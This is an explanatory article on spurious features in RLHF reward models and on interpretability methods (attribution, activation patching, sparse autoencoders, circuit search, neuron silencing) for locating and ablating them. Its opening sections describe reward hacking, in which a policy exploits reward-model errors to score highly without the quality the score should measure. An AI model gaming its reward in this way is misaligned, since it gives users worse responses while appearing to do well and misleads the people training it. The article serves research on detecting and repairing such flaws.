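# Finding and ablating the parts of reward models that reward the wrong things

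## What is a reward model, and what would a circuit for spurious reward be?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single numerical score, meant to reflect how much people would like the response. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a stage of training that comes after a language model has learned to predict text. People cannot grade every response produced during RLHF, so they compare a limited number of responses, and the reward model learns from those comparisons to score the rest. The language model trained on these scores is called the policy.

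Reward models make systematic errors. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models, including the top model in a public ranking, and found biases tied to length, agreement with the user and a confident tone. A policy can exploit such errors to get high scores for responses that lack the quality the scores should measure, which is known as reward hacking. Most attempts to find and switch off the internal parts responsible date from 2025 and 2026.

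### Training on preference pairs

The training data consist of prompts, each with two responses, one of which a judge preferred. The usual way to learn from them goes back to the Bradley–Terry model of paired comparisons. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the model sets the probability that a judge prefers y⁺ to y⁻ at

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

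Suppose the two scores are 2.0 and 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that 82 percent of judges would take the first response. The training loss for the pair is −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), which is 0.20 if the judge took the first response and 1.70 if the judge took the second. Training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out that a score has meaning only relative to other scores, because adding the same constant to every score changes no prediction.

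Developers use the scores in several ways. In best-of-N sampling, they draw N responses from a language model and keep the one with the highest score. They can also have the reward model label new preference pairs and train the policy (the language model being trained) on those, commonly with direct preference optimization (DPO). In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses and an algorithm shifts it towards those that score well. The usual objective, given in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency* (Bu, Huo and colleagues, 2025), is the average score minus β times a measure of how far the policy has drifted from its starting point.

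The optimal policy for that objective takes the starting policy's probability for each response and multiplies it by exp(r/β), up to a constant for each prompt. A small undeserved bonus can therefore have a large effect. If two responses are equally good but one gets 0.2 extra points for its bold text, and β is 0.1, the odds in favour of the bold response grow by a factor of e², or about 7.4, at the optimum. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) stresses that two reward models can rank every pair of responses identically and still produce different policies, because the size of each reward gap matters as well as its sign.

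### How a feature comes to earn reward

The Bradley–Terry loss doesn't take into account why a judge preferred a response, so a reward model can lower it by using any property that helps predict the judge's choice, whether or not that property makes the response better. Sometimes the judges make mistakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a labeller who rewards confidence in a wrong answer, and *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests that annotators may unconsciously mistake length for thoroughness. But even when the judges make no mistakes, if careful answers in the data also tend to be long, a network can predict the choices fairly well from length alone, and length is much easier to detect than care.

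*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt asks why leaves change colour in autumn. One response has bold text, several paragraphs and an invented "autumn hormone". The other correctly explains, in two plain sentences, that chlorophyll fades and other pigments become visible. FsfairX, an open reward model built on Llama 3, scored the false answer −3.0312 and the true one −3.0468. By the formula above, this is a predicted preference of 50.4 percent for the false answer, which is nearly a tie. It is still a failure, because the false answer should have scored clearly lower.

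We can't tell from the example which feature caused the problem, because the two responses differ in length, layout, tone and truth. Researchers therefore build contrastive pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt that differ, as far as possible, only in the feature under study. To study length, Fein and colleagues took correct solutions to school mathematics problems, averaging 171 words, and had a language model lengthen them to an average of 477 words while keeping the answers correct.

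Lamparth and colleagues define a spurious feature relative to a given collection of prompts and responses and a list of features. A feature is spurious if the expected true reward does not depend on it once we know the prompt and the other features on the list. Spurious reward is the part of a reward model's score that such a feature causes. Nobody observes the true reward, though, and Lamparth and colleagues accept that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause the true reward. In practice, a researcher decides that bold text or length should not count and measures how far the score departs from that judgment.

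Whether a reward for length is spurious depends on the prompt. Bu and colleagues contrast a request to "explain to me like I'm five", where people tend to want a longer and more detailed answer, with the question of what gives garlic its spice, where they want the answer and little else. Extra sentences may hold steps the reader needs in the first case, but they mostly delay the answer in the second. A reward model that rewards length in both cases is therefore wrong only on the garlic question.

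Suppressing the effect of length on every prompt also does harm, which Bu and colleagues tried to measure on a set of human comparisons. Their ordinary reward model ranked the wrong response first in 64 percent of "length-neutral" pairs and 19 percent of "length-sensitive" ones. Two existing methods that weaken the effect of length on all prompts cut the first figure to 37 and 39 percent but raised the second to 44 and 45 percent. Some of that rise was inevitable, because the researchers sorted the pairs by which response was longer and did not judge independently what each prompt called for. A model that stops using length will misrank some pairs in which people preferred the longer response. The fall in overall accuracy, from 62 percent to 59 and 58, is better evidence that the two methods discarded useful information. A version that adjusts the weight of length to the prompt reached 63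 percent.

A part of the network that detects length may help score responses correctly on one prompt and add spurious reward on another, so removing that part removes both effects.

### Where the network computes the score

The reward models in question are transformers, the same kind of network as the language models they grade. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, at each token's position. This running vector is the residual stream. Every layer reads it and adds something to it. In the notation of Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, the vector after layer ℓ is

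h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ.

The two additions come from the layer's two sublayers. The attention sublayer consists of several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) sublayer works on each position separately. It expands the vector into a larger set of hidden units, called neurons, passes these through a nonlinear function and compresses the result back to the original size. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so researchers also look for directions in the residual stream (particular combinations of its coordinates) that each track one concept. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) automates this search. It is a separate network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called SAE features, and rebuilds each hidden state from the few that are active.

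To turn a language model into a reward model, developers attach a small linear map, the reward head, in place of the part that predicts the next word. The head takes the last hidden state h at the final token of the response and computes

r = w_r·h + b,

where w_r is a vector of learned weights and b is a constant. The final token is the natural place to read because these models process text from left to right, and no earlier position has access to the whole response. In the standard recipe, according to *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026), the outputs at all the other tokens go to waste. (Some newer reward models work differently: the generative ones in *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) write a critique before they give a score.)

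The layers only ever add to the residual stream, and the head is linear, so the score splits into a sum. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a software library for examining reward models, writes it as

r = w_r·h_embed + Σ_ℓ (w_r·attn_ℓ + w_r·mlp_ℓ) + b,

with h_embed for the vector that enters the first layer and with a final rescaling step folded into w_r. A model of 32 layers has 65 such terms besides the constant, and each is an exact share of the score. A share is not the same as an effect, though. Later layers read what earlier ones wrote, so deleting one term can change many of the others.

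### Ablation

Researchers find out what a part does by ablating it, which means removing its contribution and running the network again. Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of inputs, and median ablation replaces it with its median.

If a neuron takes the value 3 on a long response and 1 on a short one, and adds half a point to the score for each unit, it contributes one point to the gap between their scores. Fixing the neuron at any constant removes that point, because the constant adds the same amount to both scores. The choice of constant still matters because later layers are not linear. The neuron may seldom be zero in normal use, so zero ablation can disturb the network in ways unrelated to length. Shinoda and colleagues tried setting neurons to zero, setting them to their medians, and copying their values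 from one response to the other. Medians, which they took from 500 examples in a standard benchmark, worked best on their tests.

Projection ablation removes a direction instead of a neuron. Given a direction p of length one, Fein and colleagues replace the last hidden state h with

h_null = h − α(p·h)p,

where α = 1 deletes the component along p entirely and smaller values delete part of it. At the reward head the consequence is simple arithmetic: the score changes by −α(p·h)(w_r·p). A direction at right angles to w_r has no effect on the score there, however well it tracks length. And where p does affect the score, the projection removes everything that lies along it, including any sign of quality that happens to point the same way.

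### What counts as a circuit

A circuit is a set of components and the connections between them that carry out an identifiable computation. In the best-known example, which Barez and colleagues retell, a small transformer is given the sequence A B C A B and must predict C. One attention head copies information about each token to the next position, so the position of C holds information about the B before it. A second head, operating at the last B, uses that information to locate C and raises its probability. Someone who understands these two steps can predict what the network will do with a new sequence and what will go wrong if either head is missing.

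Researchers test a proposed circuit by ablation. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) calls a circuit faithful if the behaviour survives when everything outside the circuit is ablated, and reports that researchers generally accept 80 percent of the full effect. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) adds that a circuit should include every part the network uses for the behaviour and no unnecessary ones. Circuits found in practice seldom meet all three criteria. Barez and colleagues estimate that they typically explain 60 to 80 percent of the variation in a behaviour, partly because networks can often produce the same result in several ways.

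A circuit for spurious length reward might consist of attention heads that gather evidence of position from across the response, middle-layer neurons that turn it into a signal for "long", and a later sublayer that writes the signal along w_r at the final token. To call this a circuit, a researcher would have to show that ablating the rest of the network preserves the score gap between long and short versions of the same answer, and that ablating these parts closes it. Ablating these parts should not change the gap between right and wrong answers.

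People often say "circuit" when they have identified much less. At the weakest, they have identified only a layer, where thousands of neurons do unrelated work. A direction is more specific because it identifies a signal in that layer, but it doesn't show which components wrote the signal or what other information the direction carries. A set of neurons consists of actual parts of the network, and a researcher could trace their incoming and outgoing weights, though each neuron may serve other purposes too. An SAE feature is slightly better if it responds to one recognisable thing, because it then has a meaning as well as a location, but it belongs to the autoencoder's approximation of the network. Neurons and SAE features can both serve as nodes, but without the connections they are only candidates for a circuit. Fein and colleagues call their method "mechanistic" in the narrow sense that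 removing a direction changes the score, and they disclaim any circuit-level explanation.

### Locating a part, repairing the score, changing the policy

Experiments in this field can support three quite different claims, and it is easy to slide from one to the next.

Researchers may claim to have located a part of the reward model that tracks a spurious feature. A neuron whose activity rises with response length meets this standard, even if the reward head never uses it. A stronger claim is that ablating the part lowered spurious reward on test pairs. This requires an intervention and a check that the scores still separate good answers from bad, since a reward model that gave every response the same score would show no length bias. The claim that matters most in practice is that a policy trained on the repaired reward hacked it less.

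A repair that works on test pairs may still fail in training, because training changes the responses that the reward model grades. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small Llama model against a strong open reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but they also became more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy both stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the shift. The penalty changed the score and did not ablate anything inside the network, but any repair that targets one feature and leaves related ones in place could cause a similar problem.

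The same researchers prove more generally that no measure computed on a fixed set of test responses can tell a real repair from one that moved the bias to another feature or overcorrected, even if the tester knows the true reward of every response in the set. To tell them apart, the tester has to look at what the trained policy writes and track features besides the one the repair targeted.

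## How are the parts that raise a score located?

To ablate the part of a reward model that rewards length or bold text, a researcher first has to find it. Some methods only read the network's internal values, while others change those values and rerun the network. Reading is much faster. According to Nadaf, for one pair of responses and a reward model with 8 billion parameters, dividing the score among sublayers takes about ten seconds, while intervening on every sublayer in turn takes about 30 minutes. In Nadaf's tests the two methods identified different parts, so the faster one may not be able to replace the slower one, but those tests have problems that may explain much of the disagreement.

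### Building the pairs

Most of the methods compare two responses and look for the parts of the reward model that make their scores differ. If the responses also differ in something other than the feature under study, the methods pick out parts unrelated to that feature as well.

*HARVE* (Liu, Bo and colleagues, 2026) built pairs of good and flawed answers to questions about law, policy and compliance. Two attorneys wrote or revised the questions and the good answers. GPT-5-mini, a language model, then rewrote each good answer to contain one flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat, while keeping the length and structure. Three law students reviewed the results under the attorneys' supervision. Across the 784 pairs, the flawed answer had on average 1.01 times as many words as the good one, so length is unlikely to explain why a reward model scores the flawed answers higher.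 However, any phrasing typical of GPT-5-mini will be more common in the flawed answers, because it worded all of them, while the attorneys settled the wording of the good ones.

Researchers also have to think of features to test. *RewardExplainer* (2026) uses a language model to propose them. The model is given a request and two responses, and is prompted for features that may explain why a reward model preferred one response. Each feature has to be a single behaviour that a small edit could add or remove, as a contrastive pair requires. Features can be real improvements as well as shortcuts, since the aim is to explain the reward model's preference, not to decide which response is better. Each proposed feature is a guess until someone makes the edit and scores both versions.

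Ordinary preference data are a poor substitute for contrastive pairs. In RewardBench, a public benchmark, the chosen and rejected responses in a pair often differ in content, length and tone at once. In experiments published in April 2026, Nadaf ran about 695 of these pairs (200 each for helpfulness, safety and correctness, and 95 for verbosity) through two open reward models. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B ("Skywork") gives a single score. ArmoRM, a Llama 3 model of the same size, rates a response on 19 objectives and combines the ratings with weights that depend on the prompt. The results are about how these models form preferences in general, whether or not the preferences are deserved.

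The reward-lens library includes contrastive pairs, such as two texts with the same content, one three to four times as long as the other, but only one to three per feature. With two pairs per feature, Skywork penalised a confident tone and heavy formatting, and ArmoRM rewarded both. Nadaf treats these results as rough indications and recommends at least 30 pairs per feature.

### Reading the score layer by layer

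The reward head normally reads the last hidden state, but a researcher can apply it to earlier ones too. Nadaf calls this the Reward Lens. If y⁺ is the response with the higher score and y⁻ is the other, the gap after layer ℓ is

Δ_ℓ = w_r·h_ℓ(x, y⁺) − w_r·h_ℓ(x, y⁻).

The constant b cancels. Nadaf says the preference "crystallises" at the first layer where the gap Δ_ℓ reaches half its final value, with the same sign. For example, if the final gap is 6 points, and it is 1.5 after layer 28 and 3.2 after layer 29, the preference crystallises at layer 29.

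Skywork's preferences crystallised about 90% of the way through its 32 layers, and this depth varied little among pairs and hardly at all among the four kinds of pair. ArmoRM's crystallised earlier on average and varied far more, with a standard deviation of 22% to 34% of the network's depth. Nadaf attributes this to ArmoRM's prompt-dependent weights, which is plausible, but two models are too few to establish it.

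Skywork may begin evaluating a response well before its last layers, even if the gap jumps there. For example, an early neuron might detect bold text and record it along a direction at right angles to w_r, which the Reward Lens doesn't measure. If a sublayer in layer 29 later reads that record and writes along w_r, the gap jumps at layer 29, even though the bold-text detector is about twenty layers earlier.

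### Dividing the score among the sublayers

The Reward Lens gives a running total, and attribution breaks that total into separate contributions. The earlier formula for the score already has this form, but it skips over the normalisation that a Llama model applies just before the reward head. This step divides the last hidden state, h_L, by its root-mean-square size, σ, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Let u be w_r with the gains multiplied in. Then

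r = (u·h_L)/σ + b = b + (1/σ) [u·h_embed + Σ_ℓ (u·attn_ℓ + u·mlp_ℓ)].

The awkward part is σ, which depends on all the outputs at once. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, faced the same difficulty in a language model with 7 billion parameters, and they held σ at the value it took in the actual run. Each term is then an exact share of the score. For a pair of responses, the share of the gap that belongs to sublayer c is

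a_c = u·c(x, y⁺)/σ⁺ − u·c(x, y⁻)/σ⁻,

and the shares of the embedding and all the sublayers add up to the gap.

Nadaf treats the normalisation as part of w_r, which is only approximately right because σ differs between the two responses. The approximation is rougher for ArmoRM, where he averages the weight vectors of the 19 objectives into one, so the shares add up to an average rating and not to the score ArmoRM gives.

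The MLP of the last layer (layer 31, counting from 0) was among the ten largest contributors in at least 192 of 200 pairs, in both models and for each of the three dimensions in Nadaf's table. In Skywork, the MLPs just before it were almost as consistent, with the MLP of layer 30 in the top ten for 195 to 197 pairs. In ArmoRM, the other top contributors varied more from pair to pair. For safety, its second most frequent contributor was the MLP of layer 12, which was in the top ten for 139 pairs.

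These results are of limited use for finding spurious reward. Nadaf compared Skywork's ten leading sublayers for helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity, and any two of the lists shared at least nine entries. ArmoRM's lists shared six to eight. In Skywork, attribution had found the sublayers that produce the score, whatever the reason for the score. Ablating Skywork's last MLP to remove a length bias would therefore also remove much of what the model adds to the score for correct answers.

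### Replacing activations

Activation patching copies a value from one run of the network into another. To study a length bias, a researcher might use a long and a short version of the same answer, where the long one scores higher. In noising, the researcher runs the long version but overwrites one component's output with its value from the short version. If the score falls, the extra reward depended on that output. In denoising, the researcher runs the short version and inserts a value from the long one. If the score rises, that value was enough on its own to produce some of the extra reward. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) therefore connects noising with necessity and denoising with sufficiency.

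Noising and denoising can give different answers. Suppose that two attention heads both detect bullet points, and that a later neuron adds a point to the score if either head is active. Noising one head changes nothing, because the other still activates the neuron, so a researcher who used only noising would conclude that neither head mattered. Denoising either head adds the whole point. If the neuron instead needs both heads to be active, noising either one removes the point, and denoising only one adds nothing. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) makes the same distinction, describing denoising as more informative in "or" cases like the first and noising as more informative in "and" cases like the second.

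The remaining mode in Nadaf's library is zero ablation, which needs no second response but is more likely to give later layers something unfamiliar.

### A case where attribution and patching disagree

Consider a toy reward model with three components and no normalisation.

- E comes first and detects a confident tone. It writes e = 1 for a confident response and e = 0 for a plain one, in a direction at right angles to w_r.
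- L reads e and adds l = 4e to the score.
- M comes last. It reads both e and l, and adds 5e − l, so it brings the total up to 5e whatever L did.

The confident response scores 4 + 1 = 5 and the plain one scores 0. Noising the components one at a time on the confident response gives these results:

| Component | Share of the gap | Fall in score when noised | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | 5 | L and M both drop to 0 |
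| L | 4 | 0 | M rises from 1 to 5 |
| M | 1 | 1 | Nothing comes after M |

Attribution ranks L first and E last, and patching reverses the order, so the Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1, is −1. Both rankings are correct because the methods measure different things. Attribution measures what each component adds to the score directly, while patching measures how much of the score would be lost without that component. The two figures for M are the same because no later component depends on M's output.

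Real networks contain components that behave somewhat like M. McGrath and colleagues gave their language model prompts that called for a fact, such as the sport that a named athlete plays. They then replaced one layer's output with its outputs on 15 other prompts. In the examples they describe, when they did this to an attention layer, a later attention layer contributed more to the correct answer, which offset part of the drop in the answer's score. They call this the Hydra effect. Late MLP layers also tended to lower the score of the model's leading answer, and they lowered it less after the ablation, which offset more of the drop. In most layers, the layer's direct contribution to the answer was a poor predictor of the effect of ablating it. The two measures agreed much better in the late layers, as one would expect, since fewer layers come after them to react.

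### The disagreement measured in reward-lens

Nadaf compared attribution with noising across the 64 sublayers of each reward model. The Spearman correlation between the size of a sublayer's share and the size of its patching effect averaged −0.256 for Skywork and −0.027 for ArmoRM. Taken at face value, the Skywork figure means sublayers with larger shares tended to have smaller patching effects.

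On the Skywork pair for helpfulness, the last three MLPs had the largest shares, at 5.60, 1.90 and 0.91 points, but patching them had almost no effect. Patching the layer 0 MLP, whose share was unremarkable, had an effect of 30.31 points, followed by the layer 1 MLP at 11.53 and the layer 0 attention sublayer at 6.09.

The evidence for the averages is thin. Because patching is slow, Nadaf tested only the first pair of responses in each of three dimensions. The correlations were −0.445, −0.255 and −0.067 for Skywork, and −0.282, +0.125 and +0.075 for ArmoRM. (The phrase "never positive" on the library's page is true only of the two averages.) Three of the six correlations are statistically significant by the usual test, all of them negative. But the test treats the 64 sublayers as the sample, so it doesn't measure how much the result would vary with a different pair of responses. Even for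 a single pair, the result can depend on the statistic. For ArmoRM on correctness, the Pearson correlation, which uses the sizes of the effects as well as their order, was +0.42.

Measures that need little compute have done better in research on language models. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) reports correlations of 0.41 to 0.61 between an attention head's patching effect and how much the head's activation differs between the two inputs, in models of up to 8 billion parameters. This measure differs from attribution along w_r, and the result concerns attention heads, whereas the oddest results in Skywork concern MLPs. Still, it is a reason not to assume that measures needing little compute usually fail.

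The near-zero effect of Skywork's last MLP is the most suspicious result. Nadaf explains it by redundancy, with parallel paths compensating when a late MLP is lost. This could be true of the MLP in layer 29, but the last MLP, like M in the toy model, runs after every other sublayer has written its output, and only the normalisation and the reward head remain. If σ is about the same for the two responses, noising the last MLP should lower the score by about its share of the gap, or 5.6 points.

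A change in σ could in principle hide the effect, but it would have to be very large. If the preferred response scores 10 points before the constant b is added, removing 5.6 leaves 4.4, and σ would have to shrink to 44 percent of its old value to bring the score back to 10. That is unlikely when the replacement comes from the same sublayer on another response to the same prompt. Nadaf's wording also allows 5.60 to be the MLP's contribution to the preferred response alone, not its share of the gap. The MLP might then have contributed nearly as much to the other response, and swapping the two outputs would change little.

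A third explanation is how the library handles responses of different lengths. Nadaf describes cutting the source activations to the target's length and copying them "along the shared prefix". This phrase probably means every position up to the end of the shorter text, whatever tokens are there. If it meant only the opening tokens that both texts have in common, the library would copy just the activations over the prompt. Those are identical for both texts because these models process text from left to right, so patching them would not change the score, but patching layer 0 moved it by 30 points.

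Suppose the preferred text has 300 tokens and the other has 200. Noising overwrites positions 1 to 200 of the preferred text and leaves the rest unchanged, including position 300, where the reward head reads the score. Patching the last MLP therefore has no effect on the score, because no later attention sublayer can carry information from the overwritten positions to position 300. A patch to the MLP of layer 30 can reach the final token through one attention sublayer, and a patch to the MLP of layer 0 can reach it through 31. Patching effects would thus tend to shrink with depth for a reason unrelated to each sublayer's importance. The effects on the helpfulness pair roughly follow this pattern. If the preferred text is the shorter one, the library overwrites its final token with an activation from partway through the longer text.

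This is an inference from Nadaf's description of the method, and nobody has confirmed that the code works this way or that the pairs had these lengths. A researcher could easily check by patching only the final token of one response with the final token of the other, holding σ fixed, and testing whether the last MLP's effect equals u·(c⁺ − c⁻)/σ⁺, where c⁺ and c⁻ are its outputs on the two responses. These values must be equal, so any discrepancy would point to a fault in the patching.

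We couldn't learn much from the large effects in layer 0 even if the method were sound. The MLP there receives each token's embedding and the output of one attention sublayer, so its output depends mostly on which word is at that position. Replacing its outputs across a whole response with those from another response is close to replacing the words. Replacing the embeddings would be exactly the same as replacing the words, for texts of equal length. The patch therefore shows that the score depends on the text, which it would show for any feature.

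The effect is also strangely large. The scores of the two responses in a Skywork pair differed by 4 to 10 points on average, so a patch that turned one response into the other should change the score by about that much. This patch changed it by 30. The later layers probably received embeddings from one text and MLP outputs from another, a combination unlike anything they had processed in training.

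Nadaf recognises this danger, and the library includes a tool to flag such states. The tool measures how many standard deviations a patched activation lies from typical ones, allowing for correlations between coordinates, and by default flags any distance above 2. But this distance grows with the number of dimensions. Activations in these models have 4,096 dimensions, so an ordinary one from a bell-shaped distribution would lie about √4096 = 64 from the centre. Unless the code rescales the distance, the default would flag nearly every activation, patched or not.

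The Hydra effect is reason enough to follow Nadaf's advice to use attribution for exploration and patching for causal claims. But −0.256 isn't a reliable estimate of how well attribution predicts causal effects in reward models. A reliable estimate would require many pairs with correctly aligned tokens.

### From sublayers to features

Researchers can also look for the direction that tracks a single feature. One way is to take many contrastive pairs, subtract the hidden state of the plain response from that of the response with the feature in each pair, average the differences, and scale the average to length one. The cosine between this direction, v, and w_r indicates how strongly the reward head responds to v.

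Nadaf did this for six concepts in Skywork and got cosines ranging from 0.245 for hedging to 0.323 for verbosity and 0.340 for agreement. He then added multiples of each direction to the hidden state and found that the score rose linearly, which he takes as evidence that the model represents the concept linearly. This doesn't follow at the final layer, the library's default, because the score is a linear function of the last hidden state, apart from the normalisation. Adding αv therefore changes the score by α(u·v)/σ for any v, including a random one. Nadaf's figures fit this explanation, because the slope divided by the cosine is between 2.8 and 3.0 for all six concepts. The slopes therefore give almost no information beyond the cosines.

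The directions may also capture more than the intended concepts. Confidence and hedging are near opposites, yet their directions align with w_r about equally (0.261 and 0.245). The examples used to define the two concepts probably share something else that the reward head responds to, such as being better written than the text they were paired with.

A sparse autoencoder finds directions without a list of concepts. In the version that Nadaf's library includes, the encoder turns a hidden state h into feature activations and keeps only the k largest:

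f = ReLU(TopK(W_enc(h − b_dec) + b_enc)).

The decoder then rebuilds the state as ĥ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i d_i, where d_i is the direction of feature i, and training makes the squared error ‖h − ĥ‖² small. If ε is the remaining error, h − ĥ, then applying the reward head, again with the normalisation folded into w_r, gives

r = b + w_r·b_dec + Σ_i f_i (w_r·d_i) + w_r·ε.

The dot product w_r·d_i measures feature i's alignment with the reward head, which is the number of points the feature adds to the score per unit of activation. If the feature's activations on a pair of responses are f_i⁺ and f_i⁻, it accounts for (f_i⁺ − f_i⁻)(w_r·d_i) points of the gap between their scores.

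Alignment and the difference in activation both matter. A feature with an alignment of 0.5 whose activation differs by 0.1 adds 0.05 points to the gap, while a feature with an alignment of 0.05 whose activation differs by 6 adds 0.3 points. *SAFER* (2025), which looks for safety features in a reward model, ranks features by how much their activations differ between chosen and rejected responses. These features distinguish the responses, but some may have no effect on the score. Ranking by alignment alone can put a feature at the top that is hardly ever active.

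Nadaf estimates that training an SAE for a single layer takes 8 to 24 hours on one high-end graphics processor. *SteerRM* (2026) avoids this training by using Llama Scope, a published set of SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The version it uses has 131,072 features per layer, or 32 for each dimension of the hidden state. These SAEs were trained on the original language model, so they may lack features that only appeared during reward training. *SteerRM* therefore compares SAEs trained at different places in the layer to see which better preserves the reward model's behaviour when the rebuilt state replaces the real one. Some loss is inevitable because no feature accounts for the term w_r·ε.

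The formula is also exact only for the last hidden state. For an SAE in a middle layer, w_r·d_i measures the feature's direct effect on the score and omits its effects through later layers. A bullet-point feature in layer 12 could have an alignment of zero and still raise the score by several points, as E does in the toy model, and only an intervention would reveal this effect.

### Searching for the connections

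A list of sublayers or features doesn't show how they are connected. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search for connections with an algorithm called ACDC. It treats the network as a graph whose edges carry one component's output to another's input. A researcher supplies prompts that elicit the behaviour, "corrupted" prompts that don't, a measure of how much the output changes, and a threshold τ.

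ACDC starts at the output and works back towards the input. At each component, it replaces the value on each incoming edge, one at a time, with the value from a corrupted prompt. If this changes the output by less than a threshold τ, it deletes the edge permanently. The remaining edges form the proposed circuit. In one test, GPT-2 Small, an early language model, had to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and researchers had already found all 68 by hand.

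Some of this carries over easily to reward models. ACDC normally compares two probability distributions over the next word, and a reward model has only a score, but the score gap can take their place. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, measures the faithfulness of a circuit in GPT-2 Small on a scale where 1 means that it reproduces the full model's output and 0 means that it does no better than a model with every edge cut. An equivalent for a length bias would be

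f = 1 − |Δ_full − Δ_circuit| / |Δ_full|,

where Δ_full is the long version's advantage over the short one, and Δ_circuit is the advantage left when every edge outside the circuit carries its value from the short version. With every edge cut, the model reproduces the short version's score and f is 0. If the full advantage is 2.0 points and the circuit preserves 1.7, f is 0.85.

Making the pairs is harder, because each position in the original text needs a counterpart in the corrupted text. For a confident tone, an editor can change "certainly" to "possibly" and keep the number of tokens the same. But a long answer and a short one can't have the same number of tokens, so length, the best-known bias, is also among the most awkward to search for. One option is to patch only the final token, although this would miss the heads that collect information about length from earlier positions.

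The other obstacle is the number of parts to test. GPT-2 Small has 144 attention heads, while an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 1,024. Counting edges the same way gives the Llama model up to 1.6 million. Nadaf's patching runs took about 28 seconds per sublayer, and at that rate testing every edge on a single pair would take nearly a year and a half. A coarser graph that treats each sublayer as one component has 2,145 edges and would take about 17 hours. Faster code would shorten both times, and researchers can also use gradients to estimate the effect of every edge in a few passes through the network. Khadka makes such an estimate first, then searches only the 3,000 most promising edges of GPT-2 Small. This is risky because the estimate ranked too low some edges that his search ended up keeping, and the search can't keep any edge outside the 3,000.

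Even a search that finishes can miss important components. Conmy and colleagues found that ACDC's results depended heavily on the choice of corrupted prompts and measure, and that it tended to miss components that work against the behaviour under study. A reward model might well have some components that raise the score of a long answer and others that partly offset the increase. If the search found only the components that raise the score, ablating them would leave the offsetting ones in place, and the repaired model would penalise long answers.

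## Does silencing neurons that track a bias reduce it?

A researcher can look for individual neurons that track a surface feature and hold them at a fixed value. If a reward model uses those neurons to detect long responses, for instance, fixing them should stop it from rewarding length. Shinoda and colleagues presented one such method, Causal Intervention for Reward Models (CIRM), at the ACL conference in July 2026. They tested it on FsfairX and on GRM, a smaller open reward model with about 2 billion parameters. It modestly reduced GRM's preference for some surface features and had almost no effect on FsfairX's.

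### How CIRM selects and silences neurons

CIRM starts with 500 randomly chosen examples from RewardBench. A program measures five surface features of each response:

- length, in characters
- paragraphs, counted by the blank lines between them
- word overlap, the share of the response's tokens that also appear in the prompt
- the number of exclamation marks
- bold text, counted by the double asterisks that mark it

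The program runs the reward model on each response and records the activation of every neuron at the final token. "Neurons" here include both the hidden units of the MLPs and the coordinates of other intermediate vectors, such as the query vectors that determine which earlier positions an attention head reads from. By this count, GRM has about 1.2 million neurons and FsfairX 2.2 million.

For each feature, CIRM ranks the neurons by the Spearman correlation between their activation and the amount of the feature. It selects the k neurons with the highest correlations and the k with the lowest, which are strongly negative. A neuron whose activation reliably falls as responses get longer carries as much information about length as one whose activation rises. When the reward model scores a new response, CIRM replaces each selected neuron's activation with its median over the 500 examples.

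The researchers allowed seven values of k, from 50 to 5,000, for each of the five features, which makes 7⁵ = 16,807 combinations. Zero was not allowed, so every combination silences some neurons for every feature. A search algorithm tried 100 combinations on the same 500 examples. For GRM, it selected the maximum of 5,000 for both length and paragraphs, and smaller values for the other features. Counting both ends of each ranking, CIRM silences 21,500 neurons in GRM, or 1.7 percent, but only 1,900 in FsfairX, or 0.085 percent.

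FsfairX scored the invented hormone slightly above the correct explanation on the question about autumn leaves. CIRM reverses the order, scoring the false answer −3.1250 and the true one −3.0625, so the predicted preference for the false answer falls from 50.4 to 48.4 percent. All four scores are multiples of 1/64 to within rounding, which suggests that the original gap between the answers was a single step in the computer's arithmetic.

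### The causal reading and its assumptions

Shinoda and colleagues justify the method with a causal diagram. A response x affects the score r by two routes, one through the selected neurons m and one that bypasses them. An ordinary reward model compares two responses by the total effect,

TE = r(x₁, m(x₁)) − r(x₂, m(x₂)).

CIRM fixes the selected neurons at their medians, m*, and compares the responses by the controlled direct effect,

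CDE = r(x₁, m*) − r(x₂, m*).

They interpret the CDE as the comparison the model would make if the two responses had the same length, amount of bold text and so on. This interpretation is right only if the selected neurons carry all of these features' influence on the score and nothing else.

Suppose a reward model computes 0.5c + m + n, where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the neurons m and n are each 1 for a long response and 0 for a short one. A long wrong answer scores 2 and a short correct one scores 0.5, so the total effect favours the wrong answer by 1.5 points. If CIRM finds m but misses n, it fixes m at 0.5, and the wrong answer still scores higher, by 1.5 to 1. This half-point gap is by definition a controlled direct effect, but it includes a full point of length bias through n. The correct answer scores higher only when CIRM fixes both neurons.

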